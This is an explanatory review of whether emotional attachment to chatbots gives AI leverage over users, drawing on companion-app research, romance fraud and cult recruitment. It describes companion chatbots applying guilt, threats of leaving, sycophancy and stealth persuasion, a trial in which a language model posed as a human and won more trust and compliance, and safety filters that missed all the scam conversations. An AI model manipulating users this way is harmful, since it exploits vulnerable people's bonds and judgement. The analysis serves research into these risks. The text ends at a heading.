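# Emotional attachment as leverage for AI influence over users

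## What attachment to a chatbot is and why it might make people easier to influence

Many people who talk to a chatbot regularly come to care about it. Some use companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI, which mainly offer a continuing personal relationship with a chatbot. Others grow fond of a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people mostly use for work and everyday questions. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports more than 660 million users for the companion XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika. De Freitas also cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% of whom had tried an AI companion at least once.

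The worry is that people who care about a chatbot will more readily accept what it suggests about an election, a purchase or a spouse. Public discussion of this worry often treats three claims as one: that people bond with chatbots, that emotional pressure from a chatbot works, and that it works better on people who have bonded. Researchers could establish the first two claims and still not know whether the third is true.

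### Attachment, parasocial bonds, rapport and reliance

Attachment to a chatbot is a lasting emotional bond with a particular chatbot. People who are attached seek it out, rely on it and are distressed at losing it. Developmental psychologists first used the term for the bond between infants and the adults who look after them, and psychologists later extended it to adult partners, pets and objects. De Freitas uses four established markers of attachment. Proximity maintenance is the wish to stay close, and separation distress is sadness or anxiety when contact ends. A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort, and a secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go off and do other things.

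De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. The evidence on closeness and distress is fairly concrete. In surveys that De Freitas ran with Castelo and others, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and less only than the loss of a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which makes the mourning harder to explain as a customer's annoyance at a withdrawn product. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative, and some of it is thin. For example, 18% of the surveyed teenagers used companions to practise social interactions, which is quite different from drawing courage from a trusted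 figure.

Other psychologists question whether a chatbot can serve as an attachment figure. Guler, Coskun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*, accept that users report warmth, connection and trust, especially in moments of distress. But they offer alternative explanations, including habit and anthropomorphism (the tendency to read human qualities into things). The disagreement arises partly because researchers define attachment differently. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, found three definitions. One treats the AI as a possession that supports the owner's sense of self, another treats it as something like a pet that stands in for human company, and only the third requires a safe haven and a secure base.

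It seems safest to use "attachment" for the observable pattern of seeking out, relying on and grieving for a chatbot, and to leave open whether this pattern reflects a full psychological bond. Because this leaves the question open, researchers need new evidence before they can apply to chatbots what psychologists know about how children or spouses respond to attachment figures.

Researchers mostly measure attachment to AI with questionnaires. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale across five studies with 1,259 people, as the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* reports. The scale separates emotional closeness, social substitution (talking to the AI in place of people) and normative regard, which is roughly the feeling that one owes the AI respect. Many researchers use a simpler sign of attachment, separation distress, but it overlaps with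 withdrawal, which addiction researchers ask about. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, define withdrawal as unpleasant feelings when an activity stops or is suddenly reduced, so a user who reports feeling bad without the app could score on either measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of problematic AI use, describes a sense of "incompleteness" in users who cannot reach their AI systems, which could be grief, craving or the inconvenience of losing a tool. Some scales can also miss attachment. Shu and colleagues note that robot owners who scored low on scales built for consumer products still said they longed for their robots.

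Horton and Wohl introduced the term "parasocial relationships" for the one-sided but emotionally real ties that audiences form with television and radio figures. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, a study of companion app users, reports that researchers have since linked such ties to loyalty and purchase intention. Questionnaires on parasocial experience measure, among other things, whether users sense that the other party is aware of them. Unlike a television host, a chatbot answers. Shu and colleagues therefore class the bond with AI as a special kind of parasocial attachment, one with direct interaction but without reciprocity, since the AI gives support and needs none back. De Freitas calls AI companions reciprocal, but only in the sense that they respond to what the user does. The two papers also disagree on substance, because De Freitas holds that companions appear to need things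 from the user, and much of the argument about guilt depends on that claim.

Rapport is the sense of getting on well in a conversation. It is weaker than attachment and can arise in minutes, and researchers usually measure it with a few rating questions right after a chat. The closest concept in Hwang and colleagues' list is "connection and coordination", a feeling of mutual understanding that develops through interaction. Many persuasion experiments can create only rapport, because participants talk to the chatbot once. Whether or not they find an effect, these experiments don't show how attachment formed over, say, a year of nightly conversations would influence people.

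Reliance means turning to the AI for help with problems and acting on its advice. The best measures are how often people ask for help and how often they follow the advice. People can rely on a tool, such as satellite navigation, without being attached to it. The editorial on irreplaceable AI suggests a way to tell reliance from attachment, since a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. Someone who merely relies on a chatbot should be able to switch to an equally good one without much regret.

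Few studies distinguish between these ideas. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviews 51 records on trust, reliance, attachment, companionship, problematic use and dependence, and notes that these labels refer to different processes. Only 22 of the records reported first-hand empirical findings. Yan rated 16 of those as lower-leverage evidence, six as moderate and none higher. Yan alone chose and graded the records and does not present the review as reproducible, so the grades are one person's judgement.

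### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) also counts changes in emotion. This broad definition covers both honest and dishonest methods, so it helps to compare three ways of making the same request.

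Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot about an upcoming local election. The chatbot replies that one candidate's housing plan would probably lower the user's rent, and explains why. This is ordinary persuasion, in which the user can check the plan, weigh the reasons and reject them.

Now suppose the companion writes that it will be hurt if the user votes for the other candidate. The message contains no information about either candidate. If it sways the user, it does so through their reluctance to cause pain. This makes it manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

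In a final version, the companion writes that it will leave if the user votes the wrong way. Coercion is the use of a threat to make the consequences of refusal unacceptable, so whether this threat is coercive depends on how attached the user is. Someone who installed the app ten minutes ago will dismiss the threat, but someone who would mourn the companion almost as much as a pet faces a real loss.

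The appeal to hurt and the threat to leave are both forms of relational pressure, which uses the bond to get compliance through guilt, jealousy, neediness or threats of loss. Such pressure can backfire, because a clumsy demand may trigger, even in a devoted user, reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. Two less overt forms of influence avoid that risk. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can strengthen a user's existing view without any pressure. Stealth persuasion is arguing for a position in ordinary conversations without telling the user that this is the aim. It is manipulative because it hides the aim, even if the reasons it offers are good.

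### The chain from behaviour to use

The argument that attachment gives an AI leverage over people rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the AI's behaviour produces a bond, the bond makes the person more susceptible, and someone or something uses that susceptibility. Susceptibility here means how strongly a given suggestion influences a given person.

A user's bond with a chatbot seems to depend both on how the chatbot behaves and on what the user brings to it. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, observe that chatbots can hold frequent and varied conversations over time and respond in ways that people experience as supportive. De Freitas adds constant availability, validation and an absence of judgement. Hwang and colleagues studied what users bring. They surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them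 talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot with no designed personality. How participants saw their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week the two sets of perceptions began to converge. This suggests that part of the bond is a way of relating that users carry from one system to another. To isolate what the AI contributes, researchers have to vary its behaviour and randomly assign people to the different versions. At least one month-long trial has done this with relationship-seeking AI, a model that acts to build a bond, for example by showing emotion, claiming experiences or expressing investment in the user.

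The claim that the bond makes people easier to influence is central, and it is the hardest part to test. Finding that attached users follow more advice would not be enough, since they may have become attached because the advice was good, or they may readily take advice from anyone. The direct test is to strengthen attachment experimentally and see whether the same suggestion then influences people more. De Freitas proposes almost the same test, using personalisation, repeated interaction or mutual self-disclosure to build the bond, and predicts that guilt appeals will then hold users longer. The paper does not test this prediction.

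Attachment can be used to influence users without anyone intending harm. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to keep whatever holds users in the conversation, and De Freitas points to an audit of five major companion platforms that found emotionally manipulative farewell messages on all of them. An advertiser, a political campaign or a government could in principle pay or press the company to steer users. Training could also produce a model that uses the relationship to pressure users, without anyone planning it, if long conversations are rewarded and guilt lengthens them. Evidence that attachment is used in these ways has to come from what products and their owners do, because a laboratory finding that steering is possible does not show that anyone steers.

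One small study shows how easily a companion chatbot can follow a hidden aim while talking with users. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers had built, without telling them at first that it followed a strategy in its conversations. When the researchers later revealed the strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt manipulated. The aims concerned the conversation itself, such as dwelling on a feeling or changing the subject, so the study provides little evidence about whether Day could have changed how someone voted.

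### Why a bond might make suggestions more effective

The simplest explanation is that attached users like and trust the chatbot. Liking is one of Cialdini's principles of influence, which Vonschallen and colleagues take as a starting point. They also draw on the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who are willing and able to think hard judge a message by its arguments (the central route), while others go by surface cues such as an attractive speaker (the peripheral route). Affection for a chatbot would be one of those cues. It should then persuade most when the user is tired or indifferent, work on any topic, and produce opinions that fade, since peripheral persuasion tends not to last. Simple rapport ought to be enough to produce some effect, so short experiments should be able to detect it. Attachment may also produce trust. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and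 anthropomorphism on university students' use*, a study of students who use AI for learning support, summarises work in which users bond with a system through conversation before they have assessed whether it is reliable, and the bond then makes them more willing to act on its recommendations. This reverses the usual assumption that trust comes first and attachment follows. If the bond does come first, attached users should go on trusting a chatbot after it has given them bad advice.

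People who hear an argument they dislike normally think of objections to it. They may think of fewer when the speaker is a friend, partly because they do not expect a friend to be selling anything. Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, which Vonschallen and colleagues also use, describes how people cope with attempts at influence by recognising the tactics. If attachment to a chatbot works this way, attached users who are asked to write down their thoughts should list fewer objections, weak arguments should gain more from the bond than strong ones, and a warning that the chatbot has an aim should undo much of the effect. The opposite is also possible, because people may listen more carefully to someone who matters to them and so notice bad arguments.

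Reciprocity and guilt depend on the user feeling that they owe something, so the disagreement between De Freitas and Shu and colleagues matters here. If chatbots attract people by giving support and asking for nothing, as Shu and colleagues hold, the user owes nothing. De Freitas argues that companion apps engage a separate caregiving system, the motive to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed, by having the chatbot express needs of its own. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning a figure who appears to suffer. This guilt should work for requests that the chatbot seems to have a stake in, such as staying, paying, coming back tomorrow, or seeing less of a rival. It is much harder to see how it would change a belief, because pity for a chatbot is no reason to think, for example, that a tax cut will raise wages.

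Attachment can also increase a chatbot's influence indirectly, by leading users to disclose more about themselves. Hwang and colleagues describe a loop, familiar from research on human relationships, in which people grow closer as they share personal information and share more as they grow closer. Users often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person. A chatbot that keeps this information can tailor its arguments, timing and tone to the user, and Vonschallen and colleagues cite research in which messages fitted to a reader's personality, political ideology or moral values had more influence than generic ones. If this knowledge explains the chatbot's influence, an impersonal chatbot with the same information should persuade just as well, and an affectionate one with its memory erased should lose its advantage even though the user is still attached.

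Fear of loss, by contrast, requires real attachment, because rapport from a ten-minute chat gives a user nothing to lose. A threat of withdrawal should be more effective the more the user would grieve. It should produce compliance instead of conviction, so the behaviour should stop once the threat is gone. The company is better placed to use this fear than the chatbot, because it can actually change the character, remove a feature or close the service. De Freitas describes how Replika users reacted with sadness and signs of worse mental health when the company removed erotic roleplay from the app. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, cautions that the evidence connecting such disruptions, users' earlier vulnerabilities and their distress shows associations, not causes. Evidence of grief after a loss also doesn't show that users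 would obey when threatened with one.

Attachment could make users easier to influence if the chatbot replaces their other advisers. In the Common Sense Media survey, a third of the teenagers had at some point taken a serious matter to an AI companion when they could have talked to a person. A user who takes more and more questions to the chatbot has fewer people around to say that an idea is foolish, so mistakes and slants go uncorrected for longer, even if the chatbot's messages become no more persuasive. This effect should build up over months and be smallest in people who talk often with friends. It would not show up in any single conversation, so one-session experiments would miss it.

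Another possibility is that information matters more than the bond. Vonschallen and colleagues list the number, length and quality of arguments among the things that influence persuasion, and modern chatbots can keep supplying arguments. If people change their minds because they hear relevant claims that are new to them, then a curt chatbot and a warm one should be equally persuasive when they give the same arguments, and a warm one that offers no information should barely persuade at all. The claims would only have to seem informative, even if they were false. Researchers could test this by varying the warmth while holding the arguments fixed, then varying the arguments while holding the warmth fixed. Some theorists would not accept this contrast between information and the bond. In a theory called the unimodel, arguments and cues about the speaker are both evidence that a person weighs,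 so hearing a claim from a friend can persuade someone in the same way as seeing figures that support it.

Even if information alone explained how chatbots persuade people, attachment would still matter, because an attached user comes back every evening. The chatbot then gets far more chances to persuade this user, even if each conversation has no more effect than it would on a stranger. This is influence through greater exposure, not greater susceptibility. A company with something to sell might not care about the difference, but anyone looking for a remedy would, because limiting time with the app would reduce exposure but do little about susceptibility that comes from guilt.

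### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers report attitude changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by the SD lets readers compare studies that used different scales. Researchers usually report changes in behaviour, such as votes or purchases, in percentage points.

Take an imaginary experiment in which 2,000 people rate their support for a candidate from 0 to 100, with an SD of 25 points within each group. Researchers have built up attachment in half of the participants, chosen at random, and the chatbot applies relational pressure to half of each group. The average ratings come out like this:

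| | No pressure | Pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attached | 50 | 52.5 | 2.5 points (0.1 SD) |
| Attached | 52.5 | 60 | 7.5 points (0.3 SD) |

Pressure raises support by 0.1 SD among people with no attachment, and attachment without pressure also raises it by 0.1 SD. Testing whether attachment makes pressure work better requires comparing the effect of pressure in the two groups. Pressure raises support by 7.5 points among attached people and 2.5 points among unattached people. The difference, which statisticians call an interaction, is 5 points, or 0.2 SD. If the attached group under pressure had averaged 55 instead of 60, the interaction would have been zero, although that group would still have given the highest ratings. A study that compared only unattached people under no pressure (50) with attached people under pressure (60) could not determine whether there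 was an interaction.

If everyone who rates the candidate above 50 votes for them, and the ratings follow a bell curve, the candidate gets 50% of the unattached people who faced no pressure, about 54% of the unattached people under pressure, and about 66% of the attached people under pressure. The move from 50% to 54% is a gain of 4 percentage points, which headlines sometimes report as an 8% increase. In the same election, an effect of 0.03 SD, very small by the standards of this research, would add about one percentage point, and an effect of 0.4 SD, which is large for a change in attitude, would add about 15 or 16. The gain also depends on the starting share. If only 10% of people would otherwise do something, a shift of 0.1 SD raises that to about 12%, a gain of 2 points instead of 4.

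Detecting an interaction also takes a large sample. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 5-point interaction is about 4.4 points either way, so even this fairly large difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Measuring an interaction as precisely as the average effect of pressure takes four times as many participants.

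## Romance fraud, and a trial of language models in the trust-building stage

In romance fraud, a criminal builds an online relationship under a false identity and then uses it to get money. The criminal deliberately creates and exploits the bond, so the open question is how much the bond itself contributes to the payments. Interviews with victims partly answer this. One recent experiment also put a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the criminal's place during the weeks of trust-building.

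### From first contact to the first payment

Criminals make contact through dating sites, social networks or a text message that seems to have reached the wrong number. Nearly 60% of Americans who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media, according to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*, and scammers often study a person's profile before writing. They then choose whom to pursue, a process that *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes from interviews with people who had worked inside scam operations. Workers look for money and signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness and a lack of scepticism. They drop people who rarely reply, keep raising doubts or show no emotional rapport. The people who are asked for money have therefore been heavily filtered, so the share who pay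 is a poor guide to how an average person would respond.

Building trust takes weeks or months. The criminal writes every day, echoes the target's interests and values, and gradually reveals an invented past. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, notes that people who meet on dating sites normally try to see each other within weeks. Claiming to live abroad gives the criminal an excuse not to meet, and more time to build the relationship almost entirely in writing. Whitty draws on Walther's theory that such relationships can become closer than face-to-face ones because writers choose which side of themselves to show and readers idealise the person behind the messages. Victims told Whitty that they read the emails again and again.

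The criminal's first request may be small, such as a gift. People who agree to a small request tend to agree to larger ones later, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Other criminals start with an invented crisis, such as a car accident with a hospital bill, which leaves the target no time to check the story. One woman sent more than £90,000 over a single weekend after about a month of messages. When a target refuses, the criminal may ask for less or go back to building trust. In a newer version, which Gressel and colleagues call romance-baiting, the supposed partner or friend offers to help the target invest in cryptocurrency through a fake trading platform that shows large profits. The criminals often pay out a little at first, then demand invented fees when the victim tries to withdraw the rest.

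Whitty's model divides romance fraud into seven stages: the wish for an ideal partner, a profile that seems to fit, grooming, the first request, further requests, sexual abuse in a few cases, and re-victimisation by the same criminal or a new one.

### Why people keep paying after doubts arise

Whitty based the model on long interviews with 20 people, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000. Many had doubts long before they stopped paying.

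Part of the explanation is sunk cost. Victims had already put so much into the relationship that one more payment seemed better than giving up. Most hoped to gain the relationship itself, not a profit. Criminals sustained that hope with what gambling researchers call near wins, losses that come close to success, like a slot machine that stops one symbol short. A victim would pay for a plane ticket, then be told of an accident on the way to the airport. One woman dressed up and took a taxi to the airport to meet a man the criminals had invented.

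Some criminals also became angry and threatened to leave or find someone else. This pressure worked on one woman with a great deal to lose, who sent money after a break-up and a reconciliation. It failed with a man who had begun to question the story. When the criminal accused him of not caring, he broke off contact without having paid anything. These two cases show that relational pressure can produce either compliance or reactance, but not how often it succeeds.

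Even when they were attached, victims asked for proof and worked hard at checking it, and criminals sent them boarding passes and forged official letters. Whitty therefore found that the elaboration likelihood model fitted romance fraud poorly. Other theorists had used that model to argue, without testing the idea, that scam victims follow strong emotions instead of weighing the evidence. Whitty thinks a better fit is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people often relieve by explaining one of them away. One victim found it odd that an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam with a Nigerian airline, and thought of Nigerian email scams. She asked the criminal about it and accepted the story she was given. Most of the interviewees said they had dismissed a warning from a friend or relative. If attachment works like this, giving people more facts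 may not help much, because they judge the facts by whether accepting them would end the relationship.

Some victims carried on even after the police told them about the fraud. Criminals sometimes admitted it but claimed to have fallen in love. A research summary republished by the SCARS Institute, which runs an online encyclopedia of scams, says that victims struggled to let go even once they believed they had been deceived, and grieved for the relationship as well as the money. The summary reports further support for Whitty's model, but it too rests on 20 interviews with victims, possibly the same ones, so it may not be an independent test.

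Whitty's paper comes closest to a comparison when it describes one man who dealt with two scammers. He left the first after two weeks, when a request for money arrived from "Nigeria". He still believed in the second, who had spent more than a year building trust before asking for anything. He knew about the scam in both cases, which suggests that he kept believing in the second because the relationship was longer, although the mention of Nigeria may also have made him suspicious of the first.

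Beyond that case, the interviews can't separate the effect of the bond from the effect of the victims' personalities. Whitty cites earlier work in which victims scored high on romantic beliefs, especially the tendency to idealise a partner. Such people might become attached more easily and also pay more readily, without the attachment causing the payments. The interviewees also knew by then that they had been deceived. Later research has done more to extend the model than to resolve these problems. Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies*, found that the model was the dominant framework in research from 2000 to 2021, but noted that it has limitations and that almost all the studies of victims used data from richer Western countries. Asyalı et al. (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, propose a new stage model for scams that combine romance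 with investment, in which criminals also exploit people's wish to improve themselves.

### What victims report losing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $1.48 billion in romance scam losses in 2025, up 22% from 2024. The FTC (2026) wrote "million" in its notice, evidently by mistake, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* puts the agency's total for the first nine months alone at more than $1.16 billion.

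The same data suggest that people who pay repeatedly account for much of the money lost. From July to September 2025, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million, an average of roughly $35,500 each, but the median loss was $2,218. Most of the money must therefore have come from a minority who lost very large sums, whether in one payment or many.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, up from $672 million in 2024. These figures shouldn't be added to the FTC's, because a victim can complain to both agencies. The FBI separately counts $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which often begins on dating apps, on social media or by text. Some of those losses also depended on a relationship with the scammer, but the share is unknown.

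The City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* records 10,784 reports for 2025 and an average loss of £9,500. Reports rose 29%, though the police think this is partly because victims are more willing to come forward. Australians reported A$28.7 million in romance losses, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. These totals leave out victims who told nobody.

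Few victims mention AI. According to Security Point Break (2026), the FBI linked just over $19 million of the 2025 romance fraud losses to AI, or about 2%. The true share could be much higher, since someone who receives a well-written message can't tell whether AI wrote it.

### Inside the scam operations

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking who had worked under threat of violence in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

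The researchers used the interviews to map one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them (87%) contacted targets and built trust. The other 40 or so managed the operation, extracted and laundered the money, and ran the technology. The 87% figure comes from this single division, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of scam labour in general.

Once a target trusts the invented character, the low-level worker hands the conversation to a senior colleague, who handles the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described such handovers. The victim believes they are still talking to the same person, so anyone who controls the character can use the victim's trust in it. The same would be true of a companion chatbot, whose users bond with a character that a company can rewrite or sell.

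From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies. The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so their answers may not represent the whole industry. None reported a model running the trust-building stage by itself. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models.

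### A week of texting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues ran a trial to find out whether a model could do this work. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and 22 completed the trial. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee and the other was a language model, but the volunteers believed both were people. The conversations stayed platonic.

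The model played a character with a name, a job and a life story. The researchers' software delayed its replies, added occasional typing errors and prompted it to start a conversation after a long silence. The software used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o for summaries, both well behind the models of late 2026. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on real scams. In the model's plan, the character pretended to be ill on the fourth day, which drew sympathy from the volunteers. De Freitas argues that companion apps also express needs of their own.

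At the end of the week, the volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner, and on average they trusted the model more (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004). It was less clear for reliability, such as expecting the partner to keep promises (p = 0.076), and could plausibly be due to chance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless mobile app. The model's request succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about 10 people) and the human's with 18% (about 4).

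The paper calls this difference significant but reports no test of it. Because every volunteer had both partners, its significance depends on how many people agreed to both requests, which the paper also leaves out. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, a standard test (McNemar's exact test) gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18. Only complete overlap would bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

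The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier as a friend's project. Some volunteers may simply have preferred a productivity app. Attention is another possible explanation, since the volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, which could chat at any hour, while the human partners took part during their regular work. Those partners had six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably have done better.

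The compliance rates don't predict how many people would hand over money. The volunteers were asked to install an app, which cost them nothing. They also knew they were in a study, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made the request seem safe.

The trial provides good evidence that a model can pass as a person for a week and win at least as much trust as a lightly trained human. The evidence that it gets more compliance is much weaker. The trial provides almost no evidence about whether the trust caused the compliance, because no group received the same request without a week of conversation first, and the paper doesn't report whether volunteers who trusted a partner more were more likely to install the app. The week of chatting may also have produced more rapport than attachment.

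### How far the comparison with companion apps goes

This trial is hard to apply to companion apps, mainly because the volunteers thought the model was human. One of them had asked whether the partner was using AI, accepted a denial, and afterwards could hardly believe that the new friend wasn't real. Users of Replika or Character.AI know from the start that they are talking to a chatbot. Knowing this might make them more cautious, or less, since people don't usually expect software to try to get their money. Experiments that change only whether the partner is labelled as AI can test this.

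Some parts of the comparison hold. The victims Whitty studied described messages every morning and evening that became part of their routine, and a companion app can provide the same contact without effort. A chatbot can also use a user's messages to mirror their interests and values. Criminals wait until the target trusts them before asking for anything, and a company could similarly time an offer by tracking how often a user returns.

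The trust-building stage is also hard to police in both cases. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial trust-building conversations through safety filters from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and the filters identified none of them as a scam. The messages were friendly, and the filters mostly look for abuse or openly suspicious requests. A filter for companion apps would face the same difficulty, because those apps sell warm conversation.

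Romance fraud relies on a false identity, unlike AI companionship. Many fraudulent relationships end when the victim discovers that the partner does not exist, although some victims go back. Users of companion chatbots already know that there is no person behind the messages, so no similar discovery can break the bond. They could still find out that the chatbot had been steering them, but that is a smaller shock than learning that a fiancé was invented.

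Scammers and companion app companies also have different aims. A scammer wants as much money as possible and loses little if the relationship collapses afterwards. A company that relies on subscriptions wants users to stay for years and has a reputation and consumer law to consider, so it has more reason to make small, repeated requests than to demand someone's savings. Scammers move targets to private channels, away from outside scrutiny, which is a step towards the isolation that controlling partners impose. A companion app might also reduce a user's contact with other people, but without anyone planning it.

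Fraud victims mostly pay to obtain a relationship that always seems one payment away, which is why near wins are so effective. Companion users already have the relationship they are paying for, so near wins should affect them less and the threat of losing the companion should affect them more.

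## Cult recruitment and coercive control as models of influence through attachment

Romance scammers mostly want money and otherwise leave their victims' lives much as they were. Some religious and political groups, and some abusive partners, gain far wider control over where a person lives, whom they see and what they may believe. Companion chatbots can be compared with these groups and partners because they also combine affection with constant contact.

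### Friendship before belief

In the early 1960s, the sociologists Lofland and Stark observed a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world by 1967. They disguised its name, but it was the first American following of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. Their paper, *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), lists seven conditions for conversion, and all 15 converts with complete records met them. Before meeting the group, a person had to feel lasting tension, tend to look to religion for solutions, and see themselves as a religious seeker. The other four conditions were a turning point such as a failed degree, a bond with at least one member, outside attachments that were "absent or neutralized", and, for full commitment, intensive contact with members.

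Converts became fond of members while still doubting the doctrine. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the movement to America, recalled that when she first felt at home in the group, she could not agree with its message intellectually. Lester, a graduate student, still had objections weeks after he entrusted his life to her. Lofland and Stark wrote that final conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

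Most of the converts had nobody close enough to notice what was happening or to object. One man was strongly attached to his mother in Germany but told her nothing until months after he had accepted the faith. Sociologists often summarise the finding by saying that people convert once their bonds with members outweigh their bonds with outsiders, but that describes only some of the cases.

Loyalties competed only when someone close to the recruit was present and knew about the group. A newly married student grew attached to Lester and Miss Lee, while his wife was visibly uneasy at meetings. One night he rushed in crying and said he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. His attachment to his wife led him to leave months before he stopped believing.

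Several other people professed belief for months but did little to act on it. They became full members only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from the others. Lofland and Stark thought that daily and even hourly contact caused the change, partly because committed members could reassure anyone who had doubts.

The seven conditions fit the converts well, but Lofland and Stark derived them from the same converts. They also mention quite a few romantic attachments to members that did not lead to conversion, so a bond was not enough by itself. Breschel notes that Lofland later said the model was never meant to be applied more widely.

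### Later studies of recruitment through friends

Other researchers still applied the model widely. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members lived in their own homes. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. In 82% of them, the recruiter was someone the convert already knew. Bonds with members and intensive contact seemed essential here too. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, identified the same two conditions after examining ten case studies.

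Weak outside ties did not seem essential. The Buddhist movement encouraged members to keep up their other friendships, partly because every friend was a possible recruit. Snow and Phillips suggest that breaking with outsiders matters more in groups that live communally or that the public regards as strange.

They also doubted that personal troubles explained conversion. Members recalled an average of three problems each from before they joined, but surveys found similar problems among Americans in general. Converts also tend to reinterpret their past in light of their new beliefs. The same caution applies to attached chatbot users who say they were lonely before they found the app.

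Some groups deliberately befriend potential recruits before introducing their beliefs. *Networks and Religion* (2014) describes research by Stark and Bainbridge on Mormon recruitment, in which ordinary members did more than missionaries to bring people in. Written instructions told members to avoid or play down religion while making friends, and to mention their faith only later. Lewis disputes how general the pattern is in *Sects & Stats* (2014), since friends and relatives are not always the main point of first contact and a movement's methods change over time.

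Even the 82% figure doesn't show how persuasive friendship is, because it describes only people who joined. Researchers would also need to know how many friends of members heard the same invitation and declined. Friends introduce people to the group as well as giving them a reason to trust its message, so part of their effect may come from greater exposure rather than greater susceptibility.

### The group as both threat and refuge

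Stein, a social psychologist, draws on research into infants to explain why people stay in a group that frightens and hurts them. Friendship doesn't explain this well. Mary Main extended John Bowlby's attachment theory to disorganised attachment, which can develop when the person a child turns to for safety is also the source of its fear, so that the child needs both to approach that person and to escape them.

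Stein (2017) argues in *Fright without solution?* that some groups create this situation for adults. The group first breaks followers' ties with family and friends, then fills their time with meetings, prayer, study or work. The leader keeps followers afraid of the outside world, an approaching apocalypse, punishment or their own sins. With no other refuge, they turn to the leader for comfort. The comfort never lasts, because the leader is causing the fear, so they keep seeking it and the bond tightens. Stein adds that constant fear can lead to dissociation, a kind of mental freezing in which people cannot think about their own situation.

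Stein's example is a tiny London political group whose leader, Aravindan Balakrishnan, held women captive in a Brixton flat. He beat them and told them that terrible things would happen to them outside. His daughter, born in the group, lived there for 30 years without knowing who her parents were. When she was a baby, only he was allowed to cuddle her.

*Political Cults and the Use of Cultic Tactics* (Stein, 2022), a statement to the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol, lists five features of a cult: a charismatic and authoritarian leader, an isolating hierarchy, an exclusive ideology, coercive persuasion, and followers whom the leader can exploit. In Stein's account, control depends on combining apparent love with fear, so charisma alone is not enough. The definition can be applied loosely, however. Stein uses it for a political group while conceding that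 there was too little information to tell whether its leaders were charismatic.

The account fits a captive household well. It comes from extreme cases, though, and cannot show how often similar methods fail.

### How many people joined and how many stayed

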